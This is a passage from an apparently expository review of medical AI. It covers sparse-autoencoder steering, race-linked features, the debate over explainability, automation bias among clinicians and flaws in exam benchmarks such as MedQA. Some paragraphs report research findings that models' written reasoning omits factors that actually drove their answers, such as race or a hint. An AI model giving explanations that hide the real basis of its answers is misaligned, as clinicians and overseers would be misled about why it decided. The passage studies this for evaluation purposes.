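$W_{enc}$ and $W_{dec}$ are tables of weights, $b_{enc}$ and $b_{dec}$ are lists of constants, and $\sigma$ replaces negative numbers with zero. The entry $f_i$ is the activity of feature $i$. Column $i$ of the decoder, $W_{dec,i}$, is the feature's direction, meaning the pattern that it contributes to the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. Training adjusts the weights and constants to make this loss small:

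$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i \,\lVert W_{dec,i} \rVert_2$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, the sum of the squared differences between the original numbers and the rebuilt ones. The second term is a penalty on each active feature, proportional to its activity times the length of its direction. Without the length, the autoencoder could halve the penalty by halving every activity and doubling the length of every direction, which would leave the reconstruction unchanged.

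The constant $\lambda$ controls how heavily the loss penalizes feature activity. A higher value gives fewer active features and a worse reconstruction. Galichin and colleagues used $\lambda = 5$, so a feature with activity 2 and a direction of length 1 adds 10 to the loss. Using that feature lowers the total loss only if it reduces the squared error by more than 10.

The autoencoder was trained on the 19th layer of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights. That layer represents each fragment of text as 4,096 numbers, which the autoencoder rewrote using 65,536 possible features, with about 85 active at a time. The reconstruction explained 84.2% of the variance in the layer's activity. The remaining 15.8% may also affect the model's answers, but the features don't capture it.

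Training gives the features numbers but no names. A person or another language model reads the passages where a feature is most active and writes a label. Researchers can then steer the model, which means changing a feature's activity while the model writes:

$$x' = x + \gamma f_i^{max}\, W_{dec,i}$$

Here $x'$ is the changed activity, $f_i^{max}$ is the feature's highest activity in a sample of text and $\gamma$ is the steering strength.

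### Steering a model on medical questions

Liu, Liu and Wright (2026) tried this on medical questions in *Benchmark Integrity and Reasoning-Trace Errors in Medical Question Answering*, which also audits MedQA. They used the same 8-billion-parameter model and layer. Their autoencoder's training data included reasoning that had led to correct answers on MedQA's training questions.

They chose features by ReasonScore, a measure that Galichin and colleagues had devised. It starts from ten words typical of thinking aloud, such as "perhaps" and "alternatively":

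$$\text{ReasonScore}_i = \frac{\mu_i^{R}}{\sum_j \mu_j^{R}}\,H_i^{\alpha} - \frac{\mu_i^{\neg R}}{\sum_j \mu_j^{\neg R}}$$

$\mu_i^{R}$ is feature $i$'s average activity near these words, and $\mu_i^{\neg R}$ is its average elsewhere. Dividing each by its sum over all features $j$ gives the feature's share of total activity. $H_i$ runs from 0 to 1 and is highest when the feature is equally active around all ten words, and $\alpha$ sets how much this evenness counts. The score does not measure whether the reasoning is correct or related to medicine.

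Liu and colleagues then raised the activity of high-scoring features at two strengths. Besides MedQA, they tested the model on PubMedQA, which asks yes/no/maybe questions about research abstracts, and MedMCQA, which comes from Indian medical entrance exams.

| Test | Accuracy: unsteered | Strength 2 | Strength 4 | Reasoning length in fragments (unsteered / 2 / 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 0.568 | 0.597 | 0.589 | 1,682 / 1,886 / 2,912 |
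| PubMedQA | 0.708 | 0.739 | 0.737 | 670 / 861 / 2,187 |
| MedMCQA | 0.505 | 0.522 | 0.525 | 1,287 / 1,500 / 2,457 |

The gains were statistically significant on MedQA (P = .002) and PubMedQA (P < .001) but not on MedMCQA (P = .15). On MedQA, the gain at strength 2 was about 37 of the 1,273 questions.

Liu and colleagues do not think longer reasoning explains the gains, because doubling the steering strength made the reasoning much longer without further improving accuracy on MedQA or PubMedQA. Within each condition, responses with longer reasoning were also no more likely to be correct. But models tend to write more on hard questions, which could hide a benefit from length. The study did not compare steering with prompting for longer reasoning or with amplifying randomly chosen features, so the gains may not depend on these particular features.

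Although the answers became more accurate, the reasoning did not. Another language model counted the false claims in the reasoning, and the count did not change significantly on MedQA or PubMedQA. On MedMCQA, it rose from 2.20 to 2.38 per response at strength 2.

### Whether the labels are right

Two of the researchers read the top 15 features and sorted them into five groups, with labels such as "protocol alignment" for features that seemed to steer answers towards clinical guidelines. The higher scores do not show that these labels are right. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown that raising one group of features corrects the matching type of mistake.

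Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested such labels in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* For each of 22 combinations of model, layer and reasoning text, they picked the 100 features that best separated reasoning from ordinary web text. They then inserted a few of the words that most strongly activate each feature into ordinary text. Depending on the combination, between 45% and 90% of the features became more active, although the text still contained no reasoning. For the 8-billion-parameter model at layer 19, the figures were 77% and 59% for two sets of reasoning texts.

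Ma and colleagues used Gemini 3 Pro to test 248 of the remaining features. For each one, Gemini wrote ordinary text meant to activate the feature and reworded real reasoning so that the feature stayed inactive. None of the 248 qualified as a genuine reasoning feature.

The loss function suggests why this happens. In a simplified case where the directions are at right angles and have length 1, the autoencoder minimises the loss by subtracting $\lambda/2$ from the strength along each direction and setting any negative result to zero. If $\lambda = 2$ and the word "wait" has strength 3 along a single direction, the autoencoder keeps it with strength 2. If reasoning also has a total strength of 3 but spreads evenly over 100 directions, it has only $3/\sqrt{100} = 0.3$ along each, so the autoencoder drops all of it and keeps only the feature for "wait", a word that accompanies reasoning.

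Increasing the activation of a feature that only detects "wait" could still improve accuracy, since a model that writes "wait" more often may check its work more often. Ma and colleagues set a strict standard, and they did not choose their features by ReasonScore. But ReasonScore selects features that are active near particular words, so it seems at least as open to the mistake of treating a word detector as a reasoning feature.

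Labels can also be wrong simply because whoever writes them sees only a sample of the text that activates a feature. A sample of web pages is a poor guide to what the feature means in a medical record. In *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?* (Ahsan and Wallace, 2025), one feature had the public label "references to vehicle maintenance and repairs" but was active on heart valve replacements in hospital notes.

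### Features tied to race

Ahsan and Wallace examined whether two open Gemma-2 models, with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters, encode patients' race. They ran discharge summaries from Black and white patients through each model, used an autoencoder to extract features from its internal activations, and trained a simple classifier to predict race from those features. Only 4.3% of the summaries mentioned race. In both models, the most predictive feature was active on terms such as "African American" and on mentions of cocaine use. In the smaller model, it was also active on mentions of prison and gunshot wounds. A ranking of input words would not have shown this grouping.

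They then gave the models 500 accounts of hospital stays and asked whether each patient was at risk of becoming belligerent. Raising the feature increased the share of "yes" answers by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger. Raising a feature for white patients changed the share by −1 point in the smaller model and 9 in the larger. The models never cited race as a factor in their written reasoning, much as explanations in the hint experiments left out the hint.

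Ahsan and Wallace conclude that making a patient "more Black" by raising a feature inside the model increases the predicted risk. The direction of this effect is troubling, but its size is hard to interpret. If the feature also represents prison and gunshot wounds, raising it may add violence as well as race. The features for white patients also came from later layers, so the comparison with them is not exact.

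Switching the feature off reduced bias in a simple task, in which the researchers asked the models to invent patients with a given condition and counted how many were Black.

| Condition | No change | Prompt warning against stereotypes | Feature switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| History of cocaine abuse | 88% | 64% | 46% |
| High blood pressure in pregnancy | 85% | 71% | 52% |
| Uterine fibroids | 99% | 84% | 73% |

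It had much less effect on realistic cases. Ahsan and Wallace inserted "African-American" or "white" into otherwise identical hospital notes and asked the models whether the patient was at risk of one of these conditions. They also used written cases in which every patient should have received pain medication. The models' preference for "yes" over "no" differed by race in all five comparisons, though in one of the pain comparisons the difference favoured Black patients.

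Switching off every feature identified as linked to race, seven in one model and nine in the other, left three of the five differences unchanged and slightly reduced the other two. For fibroids, the difference fell by 0.05 from 0.51. Telling the model not to make assumptions based on race reduced the difference in four of the five comparisons, although for cocaine abuse the model overcorrected and leaned towards "yes" for white patients.

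The researchers suggest that in realistic notes, race is spread across many features and mixed with clinical concepts. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) found a similar problem in a model that assessed mortgage applications. Steering showed that information about race affected the model's decisions, but sparse autoencoders found no race features. An auditor who finds no race feature therefore cannot conclude that a model ignores race.

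### Features tied to findings in chest X-rays

MAIRA-2 is an open Microsoft model that drafts chest X-ray reports. In *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders*, Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues (2025) extracted 16,384 features from the model and had GPT-4o label nearly all of them. They checked whether a language model could use each label to predict where the feature would be active in new examples. They scored the predictions by F1, which combines missed and false detections and equals 1 when there are none.

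Only 288 features (1.8%) scored above 0.75, while 7,500 (46%) scored below 0.5, the level expected from guessing. The best labels were specific, such as one for the placement or removal of chest tubes, which scored 0.96. Some of the poor scores may reflect the labelling method, because GPT-4o saw only text, not the X-rays.

Even a well-scored label did not guarantee control over the reports. When the researchers raised features with such labels, unintended changes were more common than intended ones. For the most precise feature, only 11.3% of reports changed solely in the intended way. Raising another feature, labeled as notifying someone of findings by telephone, added a finding of a partly collapsed lung to one report that had ruled it out, and the new report mentioned no telephone call.

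Nooralahzadeh, Gundersen and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Boosts, Specific Suppressors*, chose features by their effects instead of their labels. They switched off one feature at a time in three X-ray models and counted the resulting change in errors. They then suppressed the features that seemed to cause errors and boosted those that seemed to prevent them. On 3,314 test X-rays, average report-quality scores rose for all three models.

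For one model, RadVLM, steering reduced missed findings by 654 but added 1,112 false ones, and total significant errors rose from 15,379 to 16,014. The main quality score still improved because it divides the number of correct findings by the number of correct findings plus errors. For example, a report with three correct findings and five errors scores $3/8 = 0.375$. If steering recovers one missed finding and adds two false ones, the report has four correct findings and six errors, and its score rises to $4/10 = 0.40$.

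On a second collection of X-rays, the same settings reduced RadVLM's total errors by 713, so the trade-off depends on the data. A hospital would need to count each type of error on its own images before adopting these settings, because a false finding can lead to unnecessary tests and a missed one can delay treatment.

### Small open models and large closed ones

Most of this evidence comes from models with 2 to 9 billion weights, which may not represent the largest models. The model that Liu and colleagues steered answered 57% of MedQA questions correctly, while OpenAI's o1, tested in the same paper, answered 95%. The steered model's developers had trained it to imitate a larger model, and a model trained this way can develop internal features that differ from those of the model it imitates.

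Some findings carry over from one model to another. Ahsan and Wallace found a feature in the larger gpt-oss-20b that was active on both Black identity and prison. In the three X-ray models, the features that improved reports had similar effects, but those linked to errors differed more. Researchers who find the source of one model's errors may therefore have to repeat the search in another.

Outsiders cannot inspect a closed model with a sparse autoencoder, because the method requires access to the model's internal activations. The developer can inspect these, as Anthropic did to study how Claude adds numbers, but a hospital has to trust what the developer reports. The hospital can still test the model by changing the input, as Ahsan and Wallace did when they changed the patient's stated race.

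## Whether explanations help clinicians catch errors

A hospital that cannot inspect a model can still have clinicians review its advice and reject what is wrong, but this works only if they notice the errors. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality cautions that people do not always review AI output effectively or consistently. Explanations might help them catch errors, but might also make wrong advice more convincing.

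### The dispute over interpretable models

Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that high-stakes decisions call for models that people can understand directly. The common alternative is to keep an opaque model and build a second, simpler one to explain it. The simpler model cannot match the original in every case, or the original would be unnecessary. If the simpler model is wrong in one case in ten, a user cannot tell which explanations to believe.

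A model built to explain another may reach its outputs differently even when the outputs are the same. Rudin gives the example of a score that uses age and criminal record to predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again. Both correlate with race in her data, so an explanatory model could reproduce the predictions fairly well by using race, even though the score does not use it.

One way to get a readable model is to penalise size during training. Among the possible lists of if-then rules $f$, an algorithm looks for the one that minimises

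$$\frac{\text{number of training cases that } f \text{ gets wrong}}{n} + \lambda \times \text{size}(f)$$

where $n$ is the number of training cases and size is the number of rules. With $\lambda = 0.01$, an extra rule is worth adding only if it corrects at least 1% of the cases. Rudin reports that a three-rule model of this kind predicted rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial score with more than 130 inputs.

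Rudin calls it a myth that interpretable models must be less accurate, particularly when the data consist of meaningful, named variables. The 56-term pneumonia model supports her claim. She suggests that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy an opaque model if an interpretable one performs equally well. This rule would affect sepsis scores much more than language models, because no interpretable model comes close to a language model at answering questions about a referral letter.

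Others argue that accuracy matters more than explanation, a view that *The Allure of Simplicity* calls reliabilism and attributes to London (2019) and to Durán and Jongsma (2021). They argue that medicine should judge models by the same standards of evidence it applies to treatments. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and how lithium stabilises mood is still uncertain. Convincing explanations have also done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they thought that removing as much tissue as possible would stop breast cancer from returning, until trials showed that the theory was false.

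People on both sides can be wary of explanations that a tool produces after a model has answered. Afolabi and colleagues cite a 2021 warning by Ghassemi and colleagues that tools such as LIME and SHAP can make a model seem to reason like a person when it may be relying on a shortcut, a cue with no medical bearing on the answer. Requiring such explanations might make a hospital's opaque models look better understood without making them safer.

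The dispute depends partly on how doctors behave, because a patient's treatment follows from what the doctor decides after reading the advice. Let $a$ be the share of cases in which the model's advice is right. Let $F$ be the share of those cases in which the doctor also ends up right, and $C$ the share of cases with wrong advice in which the doctor still ends up right. Then

$$\text{accuracy of the doctor's decisions} = aF + (1 - a)C$$

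Suppose an opaque model is right 90% of the time, and doctors accept 95% of its right advice but catch only 20% of its errors. Their decisions are then right 87.5% of the time. If a readable model were right only 85% of the time, but doctors caught 70% of its errors and still accepted 95% of its right advice, their decisions would be right 91.3% of the time. Rudin's case is stronger if explanations increase the share of errors doctors catch, which experiments can measure.

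### How doctors respond to wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice even when one's own information contradicts it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Wrong suggestions cut the share of correct ratings from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

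Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested whether explanations protect clinicians from being misled by a biased model. In a randomised study with written cases, they gave clinicians recommendations from a deliberately biased model, some with visual explanations. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), the biased recommendations lowered diagnostic accuracy and the explanations did not remove the effect.

One of Rudin's examples suggests why highlighting the evidence in an image may not help clinicians catch errors. Researchers highlighted the parts of a dog photograph that counted as evidence for "Siberian husky" and then the parts that counted as evidence for "transverse flute". The two highlighted images looked almost the same, so highlighting can look equally reasonable for a right and a wrong answer.

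Language models produce explanations in words, which doctors can question, and training might teach them to do so. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

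For half of the physicians, the researchers put errors into three of the six recommendations. These physicians scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, an adjusted difference of 14.0 percentage points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5%. The drop in the three cases with flawed recommendations was probably about twice the average, since both groups received sound recommendations for the other three.

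The trial had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether flawed advice was worse than none. Half of all recommendations also contained errors, far more than a doctor would expect from a good model. Rarer errors would do less total harm, but doctors might be less alert to them.

### Reasoning written by a language model

The best evidence that explanations help comes from *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026). The researchers randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to four groups and gave them 20 published cases with scans. One group had no AI, and the other three each saw GPT-4's output in a different format: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a chain of thought leading to one diagnosis. The researchers left GPT-4's mistakes in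 place.

| Format | GPT-4 right | Radiologists' gain over no AI, in points (95% interval) | Radiologists who followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 75% | 5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) | 25–31% |
| List of five | 65% (first on the list) | 2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) | 63–80% |
| Chain of thought | 80% | 12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) | 30% |

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors identify and correct a model's errors. The figures fit this conclusion when the reasoning is compared with a list of five possible diagnoses, which the researchers suggest discourages doctors from considering a sixth. But radiologists who saw the reasoning followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw only a diagnosis.

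The reasoning seems to have helped in two other ways. GPT-4 gave better advice when it reasoned step by step, getting one more case right out of 20. Radiologists also accepted correct diagnoses more readily when they came with reasoning, even if the reasoning was flawed. They followed 94% of correct diagnoses with flawed reasoning and 91% of those with sound reasoning. In the diagnosis-only group, which saw at most a brief explanation, the figures were 81% and 90%. In the formula above, the chain of thought raised $a$ and probably $F$, but there is little sign that it raised $C$.

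Spitzer and colleagues checked in two ways whether better advice explained the whole gain. The chain-of-thought format's advantage remained when they adjusted statistically for whether the diagnosis and the explanation were correct. It was no longer significant when they kept only the cases in which every format was equally right or equally wrong, but this also removed the cases in which the format could matter most. The figures for wrong advice are based on only four to seven cases per format. GPT-4 is now an old model, and it still did better alone than any group of radiologists did with its help.

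### What physicians and laypeople find convincing

When judging an explanation, a patient has less medical knowledge to draw on than a radiologist. Afolabi and colleagues took 30 questions from r/AskDocs, an online forum where people ask for medical advice, and had the three models from their other experiments answer each one. Five physicians and ten laypeople rated all 90 answers on scales from 1 to 5, without knowing which model wrote each one.

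| Model | Accuracy (physicians) | Completeness (physicians) | Trustworthiness (laypeople) | Ease of understanding (laypeople) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 4.03 | 4.19 | 3.98 | 3.83 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 3.65 | 3.24 | 3.91 | 4.03 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.49 | 2.98 | 3.83 | 4.20 |

The physicians saw clear differences in accuracy and completeness between the three models' answers, while the laypeople trusted all three models about equally. The laypeople found Gemini's answers the easiest to understand, although the physicians rated them the least accurate and complete.

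Afolabi and colleagues describe laypeople and physicians as generally aligned, but the alignment depends on the model. The correlation between laypeople's trust and physicians' accuracy ratings (1 is perfect, 0 is none) was 0.47 for Gemini's answers, 0.12 for Claude's and 0.03 for ChatGPT's. For ChatGPT, trust correlated much more strongly with physicians' ratings of logical consistency, at 0.50, while the correlations for Gemini (0.45) and Claude (0.11) were about the same as for accuracy. The ChatGPT result suggests that laypeople may notice whether an answer is logically consistent more easily than whether it is true.

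These correlations are rough, partly because raters within each group often disagreed. The reliability of the averaged scores was only 0.49 for physicians and 0.50 for laypeople, which would have limited the correlation to about $\sqrt{0.49 \times 0.50} = 0.49$ even if both groups had been judging the same quality. With only 30 answers per model, a correlation near zero is weak evidence that laypeople cannot recognise accuracy. The ratings also do not measure faithfulness.

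### Citations as an alternative to explanation

*Do I Trust the AI?* found that physicians were often sceptical of language models because they could not see how the model had obtained its evidence. A citation partly addresses this concern, because a doctor can look up the source.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested how physicians use citations. The system it tested, CORA, searches dermatology guidelines and a textbook, and shows the passages behind its answer. Each of 46 physicians answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone, then saw CORA's answer and passages. They judged whether each passage supported CORA's answer and could then revise their own answer. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, with 110 answers changed from wrong to right and 23 from right to wrong.

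The table shows what happened when the physician and CORA disagreed and one of them was right.

| Physician's view of the citations | Physician wrong, CORA right: switched to CORA's answer | Physician right, CORA wrong: kept own answer |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supports CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |
| None supports it | 17 of 50 (34%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Physicians caught nearly all of CORA's errors when the citations looked weak, but only about a third when a citation looked good. Chanda and colleagues warn that a passage on the right disease or drug may lack the fact needed to establish the answer. They also mention earlier research in which even randomly chosen citations raised non-experts' trust in answers.

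Relying on a supportive citation was still reasonable on average. For 192 questions, three physicians rated the same citations. CORA was right on 92.9% of the questions where at least two of them found the citation supportive and on 65.8% of the rest. But these percentages imply that 11 of its 24 wrong answers came with a citation that at least two physicians found supportive, so a doctor who used citations to screen for errors would miss almost half of them.

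The physicians also made the opposite mistake of rejecting correct answers when they saw no support for them. In the 75 disagreements where they saw no support, CORA was right 50 times, yet they switched to its answer in only 17 of those cases. A poor citation is a reason to look further, but it does not show that the answer is wrong.

The study did not vary the citations at random, and questions on which a wrong answer looks well supported may simply be harder. When a citation supported a wrong answer, physicians who had started with the right one kept it 35% of the time, but that figure is based on only 23 decisions. The study also had no group that saw CORA's answers without citations, and some physicians might have corrected themselves on a second look without any help.

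### What a correct citation proves

A correct citation shows that a source exists and contains the claim, but not that the claim applies to the patient. For example, a model may accurately quote a threshold for adults and still mislead a doctor who is treating a child.

*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,536 items that physicians wrote in Chinese. The physicians broke each expected response into separate points and linked every medical claim to an exact passage in a specific version of a source. They also checked whether each cited guideline applied, using details such as the patient's age and condition, the sample type, the units and the threshold, rather than accepting the citation alone as proof.

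Ten models scored 97.5–99.7% on multiple-choice questions about guidelines, but 29–66% on short cases with a stated clinical question and 18–45% on real laboratory reports with no stated problem. A score is the share of available points a model earns, and an item with a safety-critical error earns none. The formats and scoring differ, so difficulty alone does not explain the drop. Still, these models could recall guidelines almost perfectly and often fail to apply them to a particular patient.

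On the laboratory reports, the models earned on average 77% of the points for picking out the relevant information, 37% for applying the right rule to the case and 17% for stating the rule and naming a source. The last figure is low partly because the prompts did not ask for sources and the expected ones were mostly Chinese guidelines. Every model did better at applying rules than at citing them, so a missing citation does not mean the model did not use the evidence.

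Physicians also find it hard to judge whether evidence applies. When three physicians scored the same responses, they agreed least about whether a model had applied the evidence correctly. Their agreement on this point was between 0.48 and 0.69, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A doctor who opens a cited guideline may therefore still be unsure whether it fits the patient.

### Comparison with similar past patients

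Zheng (2026), in *Cohort-Anchored Foundation Models for Electronic Health Records*, proposes that models show evidence from patients instead of documents. A standard model might estimate a patient's risk of acute kidney injury at 30%. Zheng's system would return similar past patients and their outcomes. The doctor could then count the cases, remove patients who do not belong and compare those who had different treatments.

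Showing doctors similar past patients would make some mistakes easier to find. Past patients with both asthma and pneumonia would have the same low death rate that caused the pneumonia network's error, but a doctor who opened their records could see that they had gone straight to intensive care, which a risk score would not show.

Close matches are scarce, however. If six of 20 similar patients developed kidney injury, the rate is 30%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 15% to 52%. Looser matching gives more patients and a narrower interval, but those patients are less like the one being treated.

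The choice of comparison patients can also be opaque. Rudin counts reasoning from past cases as interpretable, but in Zheng's proposal a neural network still helps determine which patients count as similar. Zheng notes that the best comparison group depends on the question. For a 75-year-old on diuretics, the patients most informative about kidney injury may not be the most informative about heart failure. Records are also incomplete, often because a doctor thought a test was unnecessary.

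Zheng presents the system as a proposal, with hypotheses for others to test. A comparison group of real patients may persuade doctors as much as CORA's citations did, so one useful experiment would show doctors a badly chosen group and count how many notice.

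## What medical exam scores measure

If explanations do not reliably help clinicians catch a model's errors, clinicians need evidence that the model makes few. The best-known evidence is a score on medical exam questions, especially those in MedQA. An exam is cheap to run, a program can mark it, and every model answers the same questions. But a model can pick the right option without the medical knowledge the question is meant to test, either by using a shortcut or because it saw the question in training. The question may also be faulty, so that the mark depends partly on luck.

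### Current scores

In June 2026, Eric Oermann and colleagues at NYU Langone Health published a comparison in *Nature Medicine* of three general-purpose models and two specialised medical tools. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest on MedQA, at 97.4%, according to eMarketer's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests*. In September 2026, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, tested 14 models, none of them from the Gemini or Claude families. The best two, Qwen 3.7 Plus and GPT-5.6 Luna, both scored 94.7%, and all 14 exceeded the exam's pass mark of 60%.

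The same models also took MedMCQA, the Indian entrance exam questions, and PubMedQA, the yes/no/maybe questions about research abstracts.

| Test | Best of the 14 models (2026) | GPT-4 (2023) | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 94.7% | 86.1% | 87.0% |
| MedMCQA | 83.8% | 73.7% | 90.0% |
| PubMedQA | 81.6% | 81.2% | 78.0% |

The best models clearly beat the experts only on MedQA. They are still six points behind on MedMCQA and have hardly improved on PubMedQA since 2023. Whether a model performs "at expert level" therefore depends on the exam.

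### Answering from the options

A model that could not name a diagnosis unprompted may still answer a multiple-choice question correctly by recognising the diagnosis in the list or ruling out the three options that do not fit. Nananukul and Kejriwal removed the answer options from 2,576 questions and had another model, Claude Sonnet 5, judge whether each free-text answer matched the answer key. Average accuracy across 12 models fell from 82.3% to 50.9%.

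They conclude that a substantial part of a multiple-choice score measures the ability to use the options. Part of the fall in scores occurs simply because some questions make little sense without the options. One MedMCQA question asks for "the true statement" about a lower milk molar, and a model that cannot see the options could give many different true statements. The study also did not test doctors without the options, and they would surely score lower too.

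In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) took 100 MedQA questions and replaced the right answer to each with "None of the other answers". A clinician checked the altered questions, and the researchers kept the 68 for which the new option was correct. All six models did worse on the altered questions than on the originals. The researchers argued that a model that reasons through a case should do equally well on both versions, because the medicine has not changed.

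| Model | Original questions | Right answer replaced | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.6% | 83.8% | 8.8 |
| o3-mini | 95.6% | 79.4% | 16.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.2% | 61.8% | 26.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 92.6% | 58.8% | 33.8 |
| GPT-4o | 85.3% | 48.5% | 36.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.9% | 42.6% | 38.2 |

These figures come from the article's table. The article's text attributes the drops for Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o to the wrong models, since only the table's figures agree with the scores. The published confidence intervals also seem to come from a different set of questions, because every limit is a multiple of 1/74, not 1/68.

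Bedi and colleagues see the drops in score as a sign that models match familiar patterns instead of reasoning. The drops could also come from the wording of exam questions, which usually ask for the "most likely" diagnosis or the "best" next step and so invite a comparison between the options. Once the best option is gone, the second best can look like the intended answer. This seems to be a real difficulty, since 32 of the 100 changed questions did not pass the clinician's check. No doctors or students took the changed test, so it is unknown how much of the drop is specific to language models. Scores fell least for the two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini.

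### Retests with newer models

All six of those models are now old, but several groups have run similar tests on models from 2025 and 2026. In *CLEAR*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.2 on 400 MedQA questions, each with four wrong options. When the right answer was also listed, the model chose it 90.5% of the time. When "None of the Above" replaced the right answer, the model chose it only 65.0% of the time. GPT-4o scored 85.5% and 51.0%, close to what Bedi and colleagues had found. GPT-5.2 was better than GPT-4o at recognizing that all the listed answers were wrong, but its score still fell by 25.5 points.

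The number of wrong options strongly affected how often GPT-5.2 correctly chose "None of the Above", which it did 92.0% of the time when there was only one wrong option. The wording of the alternative also mattered. On difficult cases published in the medical journal JAMA, the model rejected a list of wrong answers about half the time when the alternative read "None of the Above", but only 25% of the time when it read "I don't know" and 20% when it read "I need assistance".

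This test may make the models look worse than they are. The main figures come from models that had to answer immediately, and letting them reason first raised correct rejections on MedQA by an average of 4.0 points. Guo and colleagues also built their questions automatically, and if some of the remaining options were still defensible, as in many of the questions that Bedi and colleagues discarded, choosing one was not always a mistake.

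Newer models do better with a warning. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (Afrasyab, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash on 100 MedQA questions, after telling them that one option might say the answer was not listed. The best model failed about one time in ten and the worst about one time in five. In a separate test, shuffling the options changed accuracy by less than five points for three of the four models, so those three models' scores did not depend much on the right answer's position.

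Models do much worse when nothing in the question suggests that the list of answers may be incomplete. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026) removed the right answer from 250 MedQA questions without replacing it. The instructions let the models abstain if no option was appropriate. The table shows how often they still picked a wrong option, first with these instructions and then with a prompt that encouraged them to abstain when uncertain.

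| Model | Picked a wrong option | With the safety prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55% | 48% |
| GPT-5.4 | 64% | 42% |
| Grok 3 | 75% | 29% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 78% | 53% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81% | 65% |

The safety prompt caused little loss of accuracy on questions that had a right answer, except in Grok 3, which also became less accurate on these questions.

Both experiments tested DeepSeek-R1. It got 16% of the questions wrong when "None of the other answers" was listed as an option. In the other experiment, where it should have abstained on its own initiative, it answered 78% of the questions. The questions and prompts differed, so the two figures are not strictly comparable, but models seem to find it far easier to choose a listed "none" option than to say unprompted that no answer fits. Patients' records do not list such an option, so the second test is closer to practice.

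### Right answers with wrong reasons

An exam gives full marks for a right answer even if the model misjudged the other options. *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?* (2026) measured how often this happens in four open models on 108 questions from the Spanish exam for entry to specialist training. Each model had to explain why it accepted or rejected each option. The share of correct answers in which the model rejected a wrong option for a wrong reason was 13% for Gemma-3-27B, 15% for MedGemma-27B, 19% for Qwen3-14B and 38% for Qwen3-8B. The models were as confident in these answers as in those with sound reasons, so a hospital could not use confidence to filter them out.

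The reasons a model gives may not be the ones that produced its answers, and having to write them lowered Gemma-3-27B's score. It got 77% of the questions right when it only had to name an option and 62% when it also had to justify each one. Larger models may make fewer such mistakes, but their exam scores alone would not show it.

### Image questions without the image

Shortcuts are easier to detect in exams that include a scan or photograph, because researchers can remove the image. In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested six models this way on case quizzes from the medical journals New England Journal of Medicine (NEJM) and JAMA. The table shows the results for GPT-5.

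| Change | Questions | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image removed, JAMA | 1,141 | 86.6% | 82.9% |
| Image removed, NEJM | 743 | 80.9% | 67.6% |
| Image removed, NEJM questions that need it | 175 | 66.3% | 37.7% |
| Image swapped for one that fits another option | 40 | 83.3% | 51.7% |

Many of the cases describe the patient in words, and a doctor could diagnose some of them from the description, so a high score without the image is not in itself a sign of cheating. The small fall in scores on the JAMA questions mostly shows that they do not test image reading. Clinicians who rated the two sets for Gu and colleagues likewise described the JAMA questions as mostly solvable from text and the NEJM ones as visually demanding.

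The 175 selected questions are a better test. Clinicians agreed that these needed the image, and the researchers picked ones with no clues in the text, which often said little more than "What is the diagnosis?" With five options, random guessing would give 20%. Suppose a model knows the answer to a share $k$ of the questions and guesses the rest with a chance $g$ of being right. Its score is then

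$$s = k + (1 - k)\,g$$

With $s = 0.377$ and $g = 0.2$, $k$ is about 0.22. GPT-5 scored as if it knew the answers to more than a fifth of the questions without seeing the images they were meant to require.

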